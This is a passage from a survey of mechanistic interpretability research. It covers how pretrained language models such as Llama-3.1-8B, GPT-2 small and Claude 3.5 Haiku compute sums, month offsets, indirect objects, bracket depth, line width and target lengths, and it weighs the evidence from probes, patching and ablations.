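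### Six months after August

Questions about months test the idea of rotation more directly because months repeat in a cycle. Engels and colleagues had found that language models represent weekdays on one circle and months on another, with December next to January. Small networks trained on modular addition also use circles. These findings suggested that a model might answer "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August and rotating halfway around the circle of months to February.

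Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums.

They located this addition with interchange interventions at the final position. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month, as described earlier, or the number of months to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly, so the MLP had apparently combined the two inputs. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed much the same pattern, although the researchers searched for the relevant directions separately for each task.

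Probes found the circle of months at the position of the word "August" in every part of the model. The model combines the inputs at the final position, so this circle was in the wrong place to help combine them. At the final position, the probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

Patching activations from one task into another provides the clearest evidence that the model represents a sum. The researchers copied the part of the layer 18 activations for "6 + 8 =" that encodes the sum, 14, into an unrelated question about months. If the model represents the answers to both kinds of question as numbers at that layer, it should output February, and it usually did. These patches worked about as often as the model normally answers such month questions correctly. Patches succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three cyclic tasks.

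The reverse patch distinguishes addition from rotation. When the researchers copied activations from month questions into ordinary sums, questions whose sums were 3 and 15 made the model output different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. A model that rotated around a circle of twelve months could not distinguish the two sums, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle. Activations from "Six months after August" led the model to output 14. Across all cases, the patched model output the predicted number, or exactly 100 more, over 60% of the time, and it never output a month.

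These patches can also show where a calculation goes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answers 82% of month questions correctly when the number of months to add is at most twelve, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer passes December. The tests also included larger numbers, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. Patching from month questions that the model had answered wrongly still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. It also did poorly on explicit problems modulo 7, 12 and 24, which should have been easy if it had a general ability to rotate around such circles.

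Some of the answers were too high by 100. Patching in "six months after August", for example, raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and the larger number was sometimes more probable. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for month questions because it never needs one. This fits the circles they found, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so two numbers that differ by 100 have the same position on every circle, and the model needs other information to tell them apart.

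### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the computation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They selected the neurons whose outputs overlap most with the part of the residual stream that encodes the sum. The same procedure identified 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28 for addition.

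Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. By contrast, removing the "carry" that Sutter and colleagues found barely affected addition.

The neurons form groups, one for each period. For 6 + 8, the period-2 group computes that the sum is even, the period-5 group computes that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the period-10 group computes that its last digit is 4. Each neuron in a group adds a vector to the residual stream, and the combined vector points to the sum's position on that group's circle. One period-10 neuron responds in the same way to "seven months after June", "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". The numbers 6 and 16 share a last digit, but they have different positions on both a 12-month circle and a 24-hour circle.

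The neurons also suggest how the model might perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain. In Llama's type of MLP, each neuron takes two readings from the residual stream, passes one through a simple function, and multiplies the result by the other. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting point and the other mainly for the amount to add. One hypothesis is that the readings divide this way because the Clock needs to multiply quantities that come from the two numbers. For ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings. GPT-J, the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the step, has a simpler MLP that doesn't multiply two readings.

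The smaller circles seem to make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. When they kept only the 28 neurons, the model lost accuracy mainly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that they missed some neurons with long periods.

The evidence is weakest for the circles themselves. The researchers trained probes to read the circles from ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the sum in the middle of a question about months. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. These changes worked on all four tasks, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. They take this to mean that the circles alone may not be enough to override the later layers.

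*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the study, says in its main text that "the proof is in the steering". In a footnote, it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the steering needed amplification. That caution seems right. The ablations and the patches between tasks, which needed no amplification, are better evidence that the model computes a sum, but they don't establish that the circles contain everything the later layers use.

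Llama-3.1-8B does represent the months in a circle, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't use the circle to add. The circle may help the model interpret "August" or produce "February", but Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model gets from 14 to "February". They tested only one model and only questions that move forward in time, so the model might handle a question like "four months before July" differently.

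### One procedure or many rules?

A neuron that raises the score of every even answer when both numbers are even is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it can't single out one answer without other rules. Feucht and colleagues would describe the same neuron as part of the group that adds on the period-2 circle. Much of the apparent conflict between the two teams' findings comes from describing the same neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues' types of heuristic include rules about remainders and last digits, and both teams found a small set of neurons in similar layers that each raise the scores of many possible answers.

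They disagree about how the rules relate to each other. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules. If that description were complete, we might expect the model to cover some remainders well and miss others, depending on what it happened to memorize. In Feucht and colleagues' account, each group covers all the remainders for its period, and the groups together do for any two numbers what the table above does for 36 and 59. The vectors they plotted for 18 + 4 fit this account, since the neurons' combined output points to 22 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For addition with small numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons therefore look more organized than a "bag of heuristics".

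The heuristic account could still be right about arithmetic in general. It covers four operations and answers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues studied addition of numbers up to 100 and looked closely at a single layer. Multiplication doesn't reduce to the same operation on every circle as simply as addition does, and the helix explained GPT-J's multiplication less well than its addition.

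Even for addition, not every important neuron seems to track a remainder. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' labels to Llama-3-8B's addition neurons. On ordinary sums, they assigned 596 labels for remainders of the answer, 808 for patterns in its digits and 387 for ranges that contain it. (One neuron can have several labels.) The range neurons could supply a size estimate like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but some of them might be periodic. A neuron with period 100 that responds to answers from 150 to 180 would also respond to answers from 250 to 280, but it looks like a range neuron if the test doesn't include those larger answers.

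None of these accounts involves column addition. On a circle of period 10, 6 + 9 wraps around to 5, and the procedure doesn't have to record a 1 carried to the next column. The tens digit comes from the larger circles or from an estimate of size. If models add this way, a search for a carry should mostly fail, as it did when Mueller and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The failure would then be weak evidence about whether the models use some other procedure.

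Whether to call the circles a symbolic algorithm depends partly on which inputs we count as permitted. The model applies the same rule to all pairs of numbers, and even to months. But it has to learn where each number belongs on each circle, there is no evidence yet that the mechanism extends to numbers longer than one token, and the model makes mistakes within its normal range. The mechanism is better described as an approximate procedure for a limited range of numbers, whose parts would each be a heuristic on their own.

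### The same problem in symbols, words and code

Feucht and colleagues found one addition mechanism behind several kinds of question. Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model also uses one mechanism for different wordings of the same problem, since wording can greatly affect accuracy. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of 2,520 multiplication problems when they were written in ordinary symbols, 96.9% when they were written as Python code and 65.3% when they were written as word problems. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B solved 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%, respectively.

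In three Llama-3 models, the most important neurons for each format overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and ablating the other neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

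In one experiment, Naganna and colleagues used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit, and that the failures occur because this circuit is in the wrong state.

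The evidence for a shared set of neurons is good, but the experiment gives weaker evidence about what causes the failures. The copied activations come from the final position in layers 16 and above, and probes can decode the answer there from layer 19 on. Copying them therefore inserts a large part of the right answer, which could correct the output even if the model made its mistake much earlier, for example by picking the wrong numbers to multiply in a word problem.

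It's also unclear whether the shared neurons do the same job in each format. Only 30.6% of them received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, though 53.9% did for addition. By a looser measure, the labels for two formats overlapped by 75% on average, far more than expected by chance. Naganna and colleagues describe this as largely form-invariant. A more cautious reading is that the formats share many neurons whose roles are similar but often not identical.

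### Expressions with several operations

To work out 3 + (6 − 2), we first calculate 6 − 2 = 4 and then add 3. A language model that has to answer immediately could do the same by computing the 4 as soon as it reaches the closing bracket. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such intermediate results in four models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied an activation from a run on an expression like this into a run on "0 + (0 − 0) =" and checked which number the model then produced.

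The original numbers were readable at their own positions until about layer 30, and then quickly became harder to recover. From about layer 31, the intermediate result began to appear at the last position, not inside the expression, and so did the final answer. So the model first gathers the whole expression and then does the arithmetic at the last position, as it does for a single sum.

But for one group of expressions, the intermediate result at that last position became readable first and then faded as the final answer became clearer. We would expect this if one layer calculates 4 and a later one adds 3, much as Llama-3.1-8B first calculates 14 and then converts it to February. Other groups of expressions followed different patterns. Different operations also relied on different attention heads, so the models don't seem to have one general routine for working through an expression. Li,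 Huang and colleagues describe the method as neither pure recall nor pure reasoning, and report that they found further support for this account when they disabled parts of the model.

### Intermediate results that are present but not passed on

Even when an intermediate result can be read from a model at the right time, the model may not use it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives a clear example in 10-layer transformers trained from scratch. These small, task-specific models aren't evidence about how pretrained models add, but they show how convincing a wrong interpretation can be.

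The models had to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives the number N, the base B and the position D of the digit, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 300, B = 16 and D = 1, we divide 300 by 16 to get 18.75, round down to 18, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 2. Across three training runs, the models got an average of 99.83% of held-out problems right.

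Probes seemed to show the models following this formula, because the values became readable in the order of the calculation's steps. At the position of D, which comes last in the prompt, a probe could read B^D perfectly after the first layer. Two layers later, another could read N / B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The final answer became readable later still, at the positions where the model writes it.

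Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions received from D's position with what they would have received for a different prompt. When the two prompts differed only in D, the answer changed to the predicted one 99.84% of the time. When they differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If D's position had been passing on the 18 from the example, swapping in what it sends for N = 500 should have replaced the 18 with 31 and changed the answer from 2 to 15. The output positions therefore received from D's position which digit to find, and nothing that depended on N or B.

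A search for the attention links that the models needed supported the same conclusion. Information about N, B and D mostly travelled to the output positions separately, and the models combined it there. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how, so the models may still divide and take remainders at that late stage. They did rule out that the quotient, which is clearly readable at D's position, reaches the output by the route they tested. Probes could also read some of these quantities fairly easily in untrained networks, so a successful probe can be weak evidence of what a model has learned.

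The same doubt applies to the carries that Dalton's probes read in Olmo-3-7B, for which swaps mostly failed. It applies less to the 14 in "six months after August", because Feucht and colleagues moved that number into another problem and changed the answer.

### Does the method change with the number of digits?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from numbers that fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently, because column addition needs separate digits. Gemma-2 reads numbers this way. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested its two-billion-parameter version on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths.

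Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and it was generally higher when the longer number came first. A model that added column by column would be expected to do equally well on 4,821 + 37 and 37 + 4,821. The researchers used the pattern of accuracy to divide the sums into three groups: both numbers have the same length, one number has a single digit, or the lengths differ in some other way. They then used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered for each combination of lengths. The important heads were similar within a group and quite different between groups. For numbers of equal length, many were in layers 14 to 17, while for the mixed lengths they were spread throughout the model.

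Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch between algorithms, but they call their evidence preliminary and leave the algorithms themselves to later work. They patched only attention heads because they assumed that heads do the algorithmic work and MLPs mainly retrieve facts. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, however, MLPs do most of the arithmetic. Heads mainly fetch information, and the distance between digits in the same column depends on the lengths of the numbers, so a model could need different heads to carry out the same procedure. To tell whether the algorithm changes or only the heads do, researchers would have to change one digit or carry inside the model and check whether the answer changes in the same way in all three groups.

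## Grammar, copying and counting in pretrained language models

In arithmetic, attention heads mostly fetch the numbers and MLPs do most of the calculating. Researchers have also studied in detail how pretrained models handle patterns in text, such as which name to repeat, how many brackets to close or when to start a new line. Much of the difficulty in these tasks is finding the right earlier token, so researchers have concentrated on attention heads. We can also test directly for a symbolic algorithm in text by replacing the words while keeping the pattern.

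### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the meaningless sequence "green seven fish lamp", and "green" appears again later. A model can predict "seven" by finding the earlier "green" and copying the word that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers learn to do this with a pair of attention heads. A previous-token head adds information about "green" to the position of "seven", so that position now records both words. When "green" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position that records "green" as the previous word and raises the score of "seven" as the next word.

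Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested for induction heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They gave it repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads couldn't rely on familiar phrases. At repeated tokens, two heads attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence and raised that token's score.

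The same components also seem to handle different versions of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for three versions of sequence completion in each of three models. In all nine comparisons between two versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other.

Induction is therefore a good example of a rule that applies to almost any symbol. It is still a heuristic for predicting text, because a different word may follow "green" the second time. We could test the mechanism more strictly by changing the record at "seven" so that it gives "chair" as the previous word. The model should then predict "seven" after "chair", although the two words never occurred together.

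### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues mainly studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. They traced the model's computation back from the answer by replacing an attention head's output along one path at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names.

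| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | the place where the repeated name first occurred |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went", the word after the first "John" | the same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that directs the name movers away from "John" |
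| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |

An induction head would normally raise the score of "went", but here the model uses the position the head attends to as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different position weakened the preference for the right answer, with at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect, so the pointer works in the same way whichever names are used.

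The full circuit has 26 heads. To score it, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 in the whole model, which preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, 87% of this difference remained. They kept the MLPs and did not work out what those layers contribute, although the model couldn't do the task without them.

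Removing all three name mover heads lowered the difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. A circuit can therefore score well even if it omits components that the model would use if others failed. To check for this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The scores mostly agreed when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the combinations that made the scores differ most found some that were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original difference of 3.56. The published circuit therefore describes the main route through the model well but omits some of what the model can do.

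Knowing the procedure also suggested how to make it fail. If another sentence mentions Mary before John gives away the drink, both names occur twice, and removing repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. So the model applies its rule to any familiar name, but the rule depends on a pattern of repetition that happens to give the right answer in the original sentences. It depends on that pattern only partly, since the model still preferred "Mary" most of the time when both names were repeated.

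### What later work changed

Rai, Geva and Yao challenged the assumption that a task has one circuit. They varied the indirect-object task, for example by using three people instead of two or single letters instead of names, and compared 21 pairs of versions across three models. The circuits transferred in both directions in only three pairs, in one direction in 14, and not at all in four. As with Gemma-2's sums of different lengths, different heads don't necessarily mean a different algorithm.

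They also showed that a circuit can have high faithfulness even when it mixes different methods. One of their datasets combined sums with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found from this mixed dataset had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit found from sums alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and most of the mixed circuit's connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks.

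Other evidence suggests that parts of the original circuit are also used in other tasks. A 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, cited in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), found the same circuit in a seemingly different task.

A model trained only on this task can solve it with far less machinery. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced each sentence to three names and two markers, and trained a one-layer transformer with two heads and no MLP. It got every answer right. Roughly, one head adds the directions for the two names and the other adds the difference between them:

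(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be more complicated because those models have many other tasks to perform. But the small model was trained on all 60 possible sequences, which used only six names. It could therefore have achieved its perfect score by memorizing them, and the score doesn't show whether the two heads would handle a seventh name.

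The deciding test for GPT-2 small would combine unfamiliar names with a change to the pointer. If the model runs the three-step procedure, moving the pointer from "John" to "Mary" should make it answer "John", and the equivalent change should work for any names and sentence structure.

### Subject–verb agreement

In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is". In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) changed the activations of neurons to see which ones affected the choice of verb form. The models relied on similar neurons for sentences with similar structures, but seemed to have two distinct mechanisms for different kinds of structure, even though the grammatical rule is the same in every sentence.

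*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found very similar circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B. In both languages, agreement depended mainly on one attention head, which wrote the subject's number (singular or plural) to the final position, where a small set of neurons in the last MLPs read it. The number corresponded to a direction in the residual stream, and shifting activations along the direction found in English could flip the verb form in Spanish.

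The transfer to Spanish makes this finding more convincing than a swap within one language would. Using a flexible search, Sutter and colleagues "found" a false rule linking a subject's gender to the number of its verb, but a direction found only from English can't have been fitted to the Spanish results. The transfer shows that the signal isn't tied to particular English words, but not how the model chooses the right noun when there are several. To test that, researchers could use invented nouns, place one that differs in number from the subject just before the verb, and check whether the verb agrees with the subject.

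### Closing the right number of brackets

The same problem is stricter in code, where one missing bracket can stop a program from running. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical prompt asked for the end of "print(str(str(str(529", which needs four closing brackets. The models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so they must predict the number in one step. All seven models were always correct when the answer was one or two brackets, but the four GPT-2 models were never correct when it was four.

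The researchers looked at each head and neuron separately and checked which of the four tokens its output favoured most. Most of the useful components were reliable at only one depth of nesting. In CodeLlama-7B, a model for writing code, 27 heads were at least 70% accurate at one depth and six at two depths. Only one head, in layer 30, reached that accuracy at all four depths. It was almost always right, while the whole model was right 96% of the time, and it attended mainly to the first function whose bracket was still open.

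Neurons are also limited in that each can push the scores only along one direction, forwards or backwards. For example, one CodeLlama neuron pushes one way when the code needs one closing bracket and the other way when it needs four. When it raises the score for four brackets, it also raises the score for three. The model's answer depends on the sum of many such contributions, so it can be wrong even when some components raise the score of the right token.

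To test this, Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough. The method failed for four brackets in GPT-2 small, and the researchers couldn't identify why. On a standard coding test, strengthening 20 heads left the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia about the same and raised Llama-2-7B's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

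These results show that a model can contain the information for the right answer and still get it wrong. They are weaker evidence that some heads implement a "sound mechanism" for balancing brackets. The synthetic data had one template for each depth, and only the number inside it changed. A head could therefore score perfectly by recognizing the four templates, or by counting opening brackets without checking whether any had already been closed. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated how well their method works. Code such as "print(max(len(a), len(b" would separate these possibilities, because it has four opening brackets but one is already closed, so it needs only three more closing brackets. A head that matches brackets should also keep working when the function names change.

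### Keeping track of line width

Old emails and many text files have lines of limited length. To continue such a text, a model has to start a new line before any word that won't fit, but its tokens don't show how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Suppose lines can hold 50 characters and the current one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were number 50, adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the word would fit. To break lines correctly, the model must use the length of the current line, the limit, and the length of the next word.

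The model estimates the length of the current line without adding up every character. Several heads in the first layer attend to the last line break until a certain number of tokens have passed, and then spread their attention over recent tokens. Together they give a rough token count. The model in effect multiplies this count by an average token length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. Probes trained at that point were typically off by about five characters.

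The model represents this count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A second curve represents the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. A boundary head then attends strongly to the previous line break just when the current line is nearly full. One head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from the ones that don't.

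Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional space of character counts harmed line-break predictions much more than other predictions. In the aluminum example, replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

The researchers also used what they had learned to mislead the model. In records of changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum text, without changing the length of the line, drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs mostly came from code or served as separators.

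The comparison between count and width looks like a general rule, because it worked for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters, and for ordinary prose on any subject. The count itself is a heuristic that depends on typical token lengths and on what certain symbols usually mean. Testing the model on lines made up entirely of very short or very long tokens would show how far the corrections can go. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model determines the width when earlier lines differ, and how it handles words that take several tokens.

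Other models have a similar ability to varying degrees. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on text with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because Pythia-410M scored 63.8% and the larger GPT-2 XL scored 19.7%. T-Tech thinks training data matters more. It also found smooth curves for line position in the stronger models, but used only probes and similar measurements.

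*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that deleting the three main directions for character count raised a model's average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines of 150, while deleting random directions had no effect. Deleting an idealized helix fitted to the same counts made little difference within the normal range. The model evidently depends on the count, but an idealized geometric description can miss the part of the representation that the model uses.

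### Counting down to a target

Fitting words into a line is one task that requires comparing the current position with a target length. Dunefsky and colleagues found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that seems to make this comparison in many kinds of text. They started with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always got the length right for targets below 11 words, and its median error was less than four words at a target of 24.

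Their patching test used pairs of requests for sentences that end in the same word but differ in length. Suppose one request asks for 12 words and the other for 8, both ending in "telescope", and the model's two sentences begin with the same seven words. The researchers stopped the longer sentence after those seven words and replaced the activations at the token "-word" in its request with those from the 8-word request. If these activations carry the target length, the model should now write "telescope" as the eighth word. The score for "telescope" rose sharply when they patched layers from about 4 to 18. Patching after layer 18 had almost no effect, so later tokens must have received the length by then.

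Three attention heads in layer 18 produced large outputs when they attended to "-word". One was most active early in the sentence, another began to respond around the middle, and the third peaked near the end. Their combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length, for both short and long targets. The patching test is good evidence that the model uses the stored length at this depth. The evidence that these three heads are involved is less direct, because the researchers identified them by the size of their outputs and didn't ablate them.

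The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. The researchers gave it two random strings of letters and digits, each 30, 40 or 50 characters long, followed by a third. Because the strings were random, the model couldn't have recalled where they ended. The researchers then replaced the activations at the marks that closed the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. The model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the whole prompt contained shorter strings. The model therefore stores an inferred length where a string ends and uses it to predict the length of the next one.

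The stored lengths looked similar across random strings, DNA sequences and requests for sentences when the researchers compared the vectors that the three heads read to locate a target. A length in one kind of text resembled a proportional length in another, as if the model used one scale with different units. Position and target again lay on two curves, aligned so that they usually matched best when the position reached the target. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same arrangement, but two of the three researchers had also worked on that study, and similar curves don't prove that the two models carry out every step in the same way.

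To find other uses of the mechanism, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the output of layer 18's attention at a given distance from the end of a sentence. They ran these probes on 10,000 samples of unlabelled text and 5,000 conversations, had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize the strongest responses, and selected interesting ones by hand. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in text tables, and strings that always have 64 characters, as well as in haikus and lists of coin tosses. Another example, a series of DNA sequences of equal length, had suggested the experiment with repeated strings. These hand-picked examples show that the mechanism may have a wide range of uses, but they don't show how often the model relies on it.

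This is stronger evidence of a reusable rule than the bracket results, because the content and even the unit of length can change. Some of the targets still come from familiar patterns. For example, the model must have learned how long a tweet can be before it can count down to the end of one. The countdown is also approximate, because it becomes less accurate as sentences get longer.

Copying a value from one task into another would show whether the model uses one scale for both. Feucht and colleagues moved a sum from ordinary arithmetic into a question about months, and the model answered with the predicted month. The equivalent test here would copy a target length from a DNA sequence into a request for a sentence, convert it with the ratio already measured, and check whether the sentence ends at the predicted word.

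## Logic and multi-step reasoning in pretrained language models

Researchers know much more about how pretrained models add small numbers or choose the right name than about how they follow an argument or make a plan. The methods described so far work best on tasks with a known correct procedure, a short answer, and matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Addition problems meet all three conditions. The rules of column addition determine exactly how swapping a carry should change the answer, and the model's answer is often a single token that researchers can compare with the expected one.

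### When there is more than one right route

Suppose that p is true, and that p implies q, p implies r, q implies s and r implies s. We can prove s through q or through r. If researchers change a model's internal value for q from true to false, the model will still answer, correctly, that s is true if it reasoned through r, derived both q and r, or guessed without reasoning. In a chain with only one route, the same swap would be a good test. With two routes, researchers would first need to know which one the model took on this input, which is what they are trying to find out.

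Plans are even harder to study. If three errands can be run in any order, there are six equally good plans and no single correct first token to score. A plan also takes many tokens, and therefore many forward passes. Changing one word of the problem can change which plan is shortest, so two inputs that look closely matched may require quite different computation.

Researchers can get around this by designing problems with a single path to the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues did so when they studied a small transformer on trees in which only one path led from the root to the goal. But this removes the choice between paths, which is much of what makes planning difficult. Researchers can also shorten the answer by asking a yes-or-no question, but then a successful swap can only change one answer to the other. In a sum, swapping different quantities produces different numbers, so the answer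 shows which quantity changed.

### Looking for a search algorithm in Llama

In 2025, Eberle and colleagues described studies of the algorithms that language models learn as "sparse", and proposed a research programme called AlgEval to produce more of them. It starts with a library of primitives, basic operations that many algorithms share, such as copying a token or detecting a duplicate. Researchers would draw candidate primitives from the theory of algorithms or from what they observe in models. They would then collect simple tasks that need particular primitives, and record which mechanisms carry out each primitive and how to detect those mechanisms. Finally, they would study how primitives combine into longer procedures, and ablate them to check that they matter. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is an early example of primitives combined into a longer procedure.

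They illustrated the approach with a small case study of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. The prompt described how a building's rooms connect, starting from a lobby, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a path led to a certain room. The map was a tree only two steps deep.

Two standard search algorithms visit the rooms in different orders. Suppose the lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2, room 1 leads to 3 and 4, and room 2 leads to 5 and 6. Breadth-first search checks all the nearest rooms before going further, so it visits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next, so it visits 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6.

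Eberle and colleagues looked for these orders in the model's layers, assuming that each layer might carry out one step. For each layer, they found the two rooms whose vectors were most similar and treated that pair as the link the model was processing. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either algorithm could search the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search, even though matching steps didn't have to be in adjacent layers. The larger model didn't match either algorithm more closely.

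Attention patterns looked more orderly. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one in 14 of the 32 layers, and significantly less in only three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention to the correct response rose around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually directs its attention along the right path instead of searching the whole tree.

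The case study doesn't identify an algorithm, and it rules out less than the low percentages suggest. A transformer can examine several links at once, but the comparison kept only one pair of rooms per layer, so a model that checked both branches in parallel would have scored badly. The comparison also didn't include working backwards from the goal, the method that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their small model. Similarity between two rooms' vectors doesn't show that the model is using the link between them. Researchers could test this by swapping the stored link and checking whether "yes" becomes "no".

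### Turning words into variables

The most complete account of a symbolic procedure in a large pretrained model concerns a much simpler task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns made of random words. Each prompt contains two complete examples and one incomplete one:

dog lamp dog

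green chair green

fish seven …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "fish". If the examples were "dog lamp lamp" and "green chair chair", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "seven". The words are unrelated, so word associations can't help. The model got 95% of such problems right.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in order:

| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they contribute |
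|---|---|---|---|
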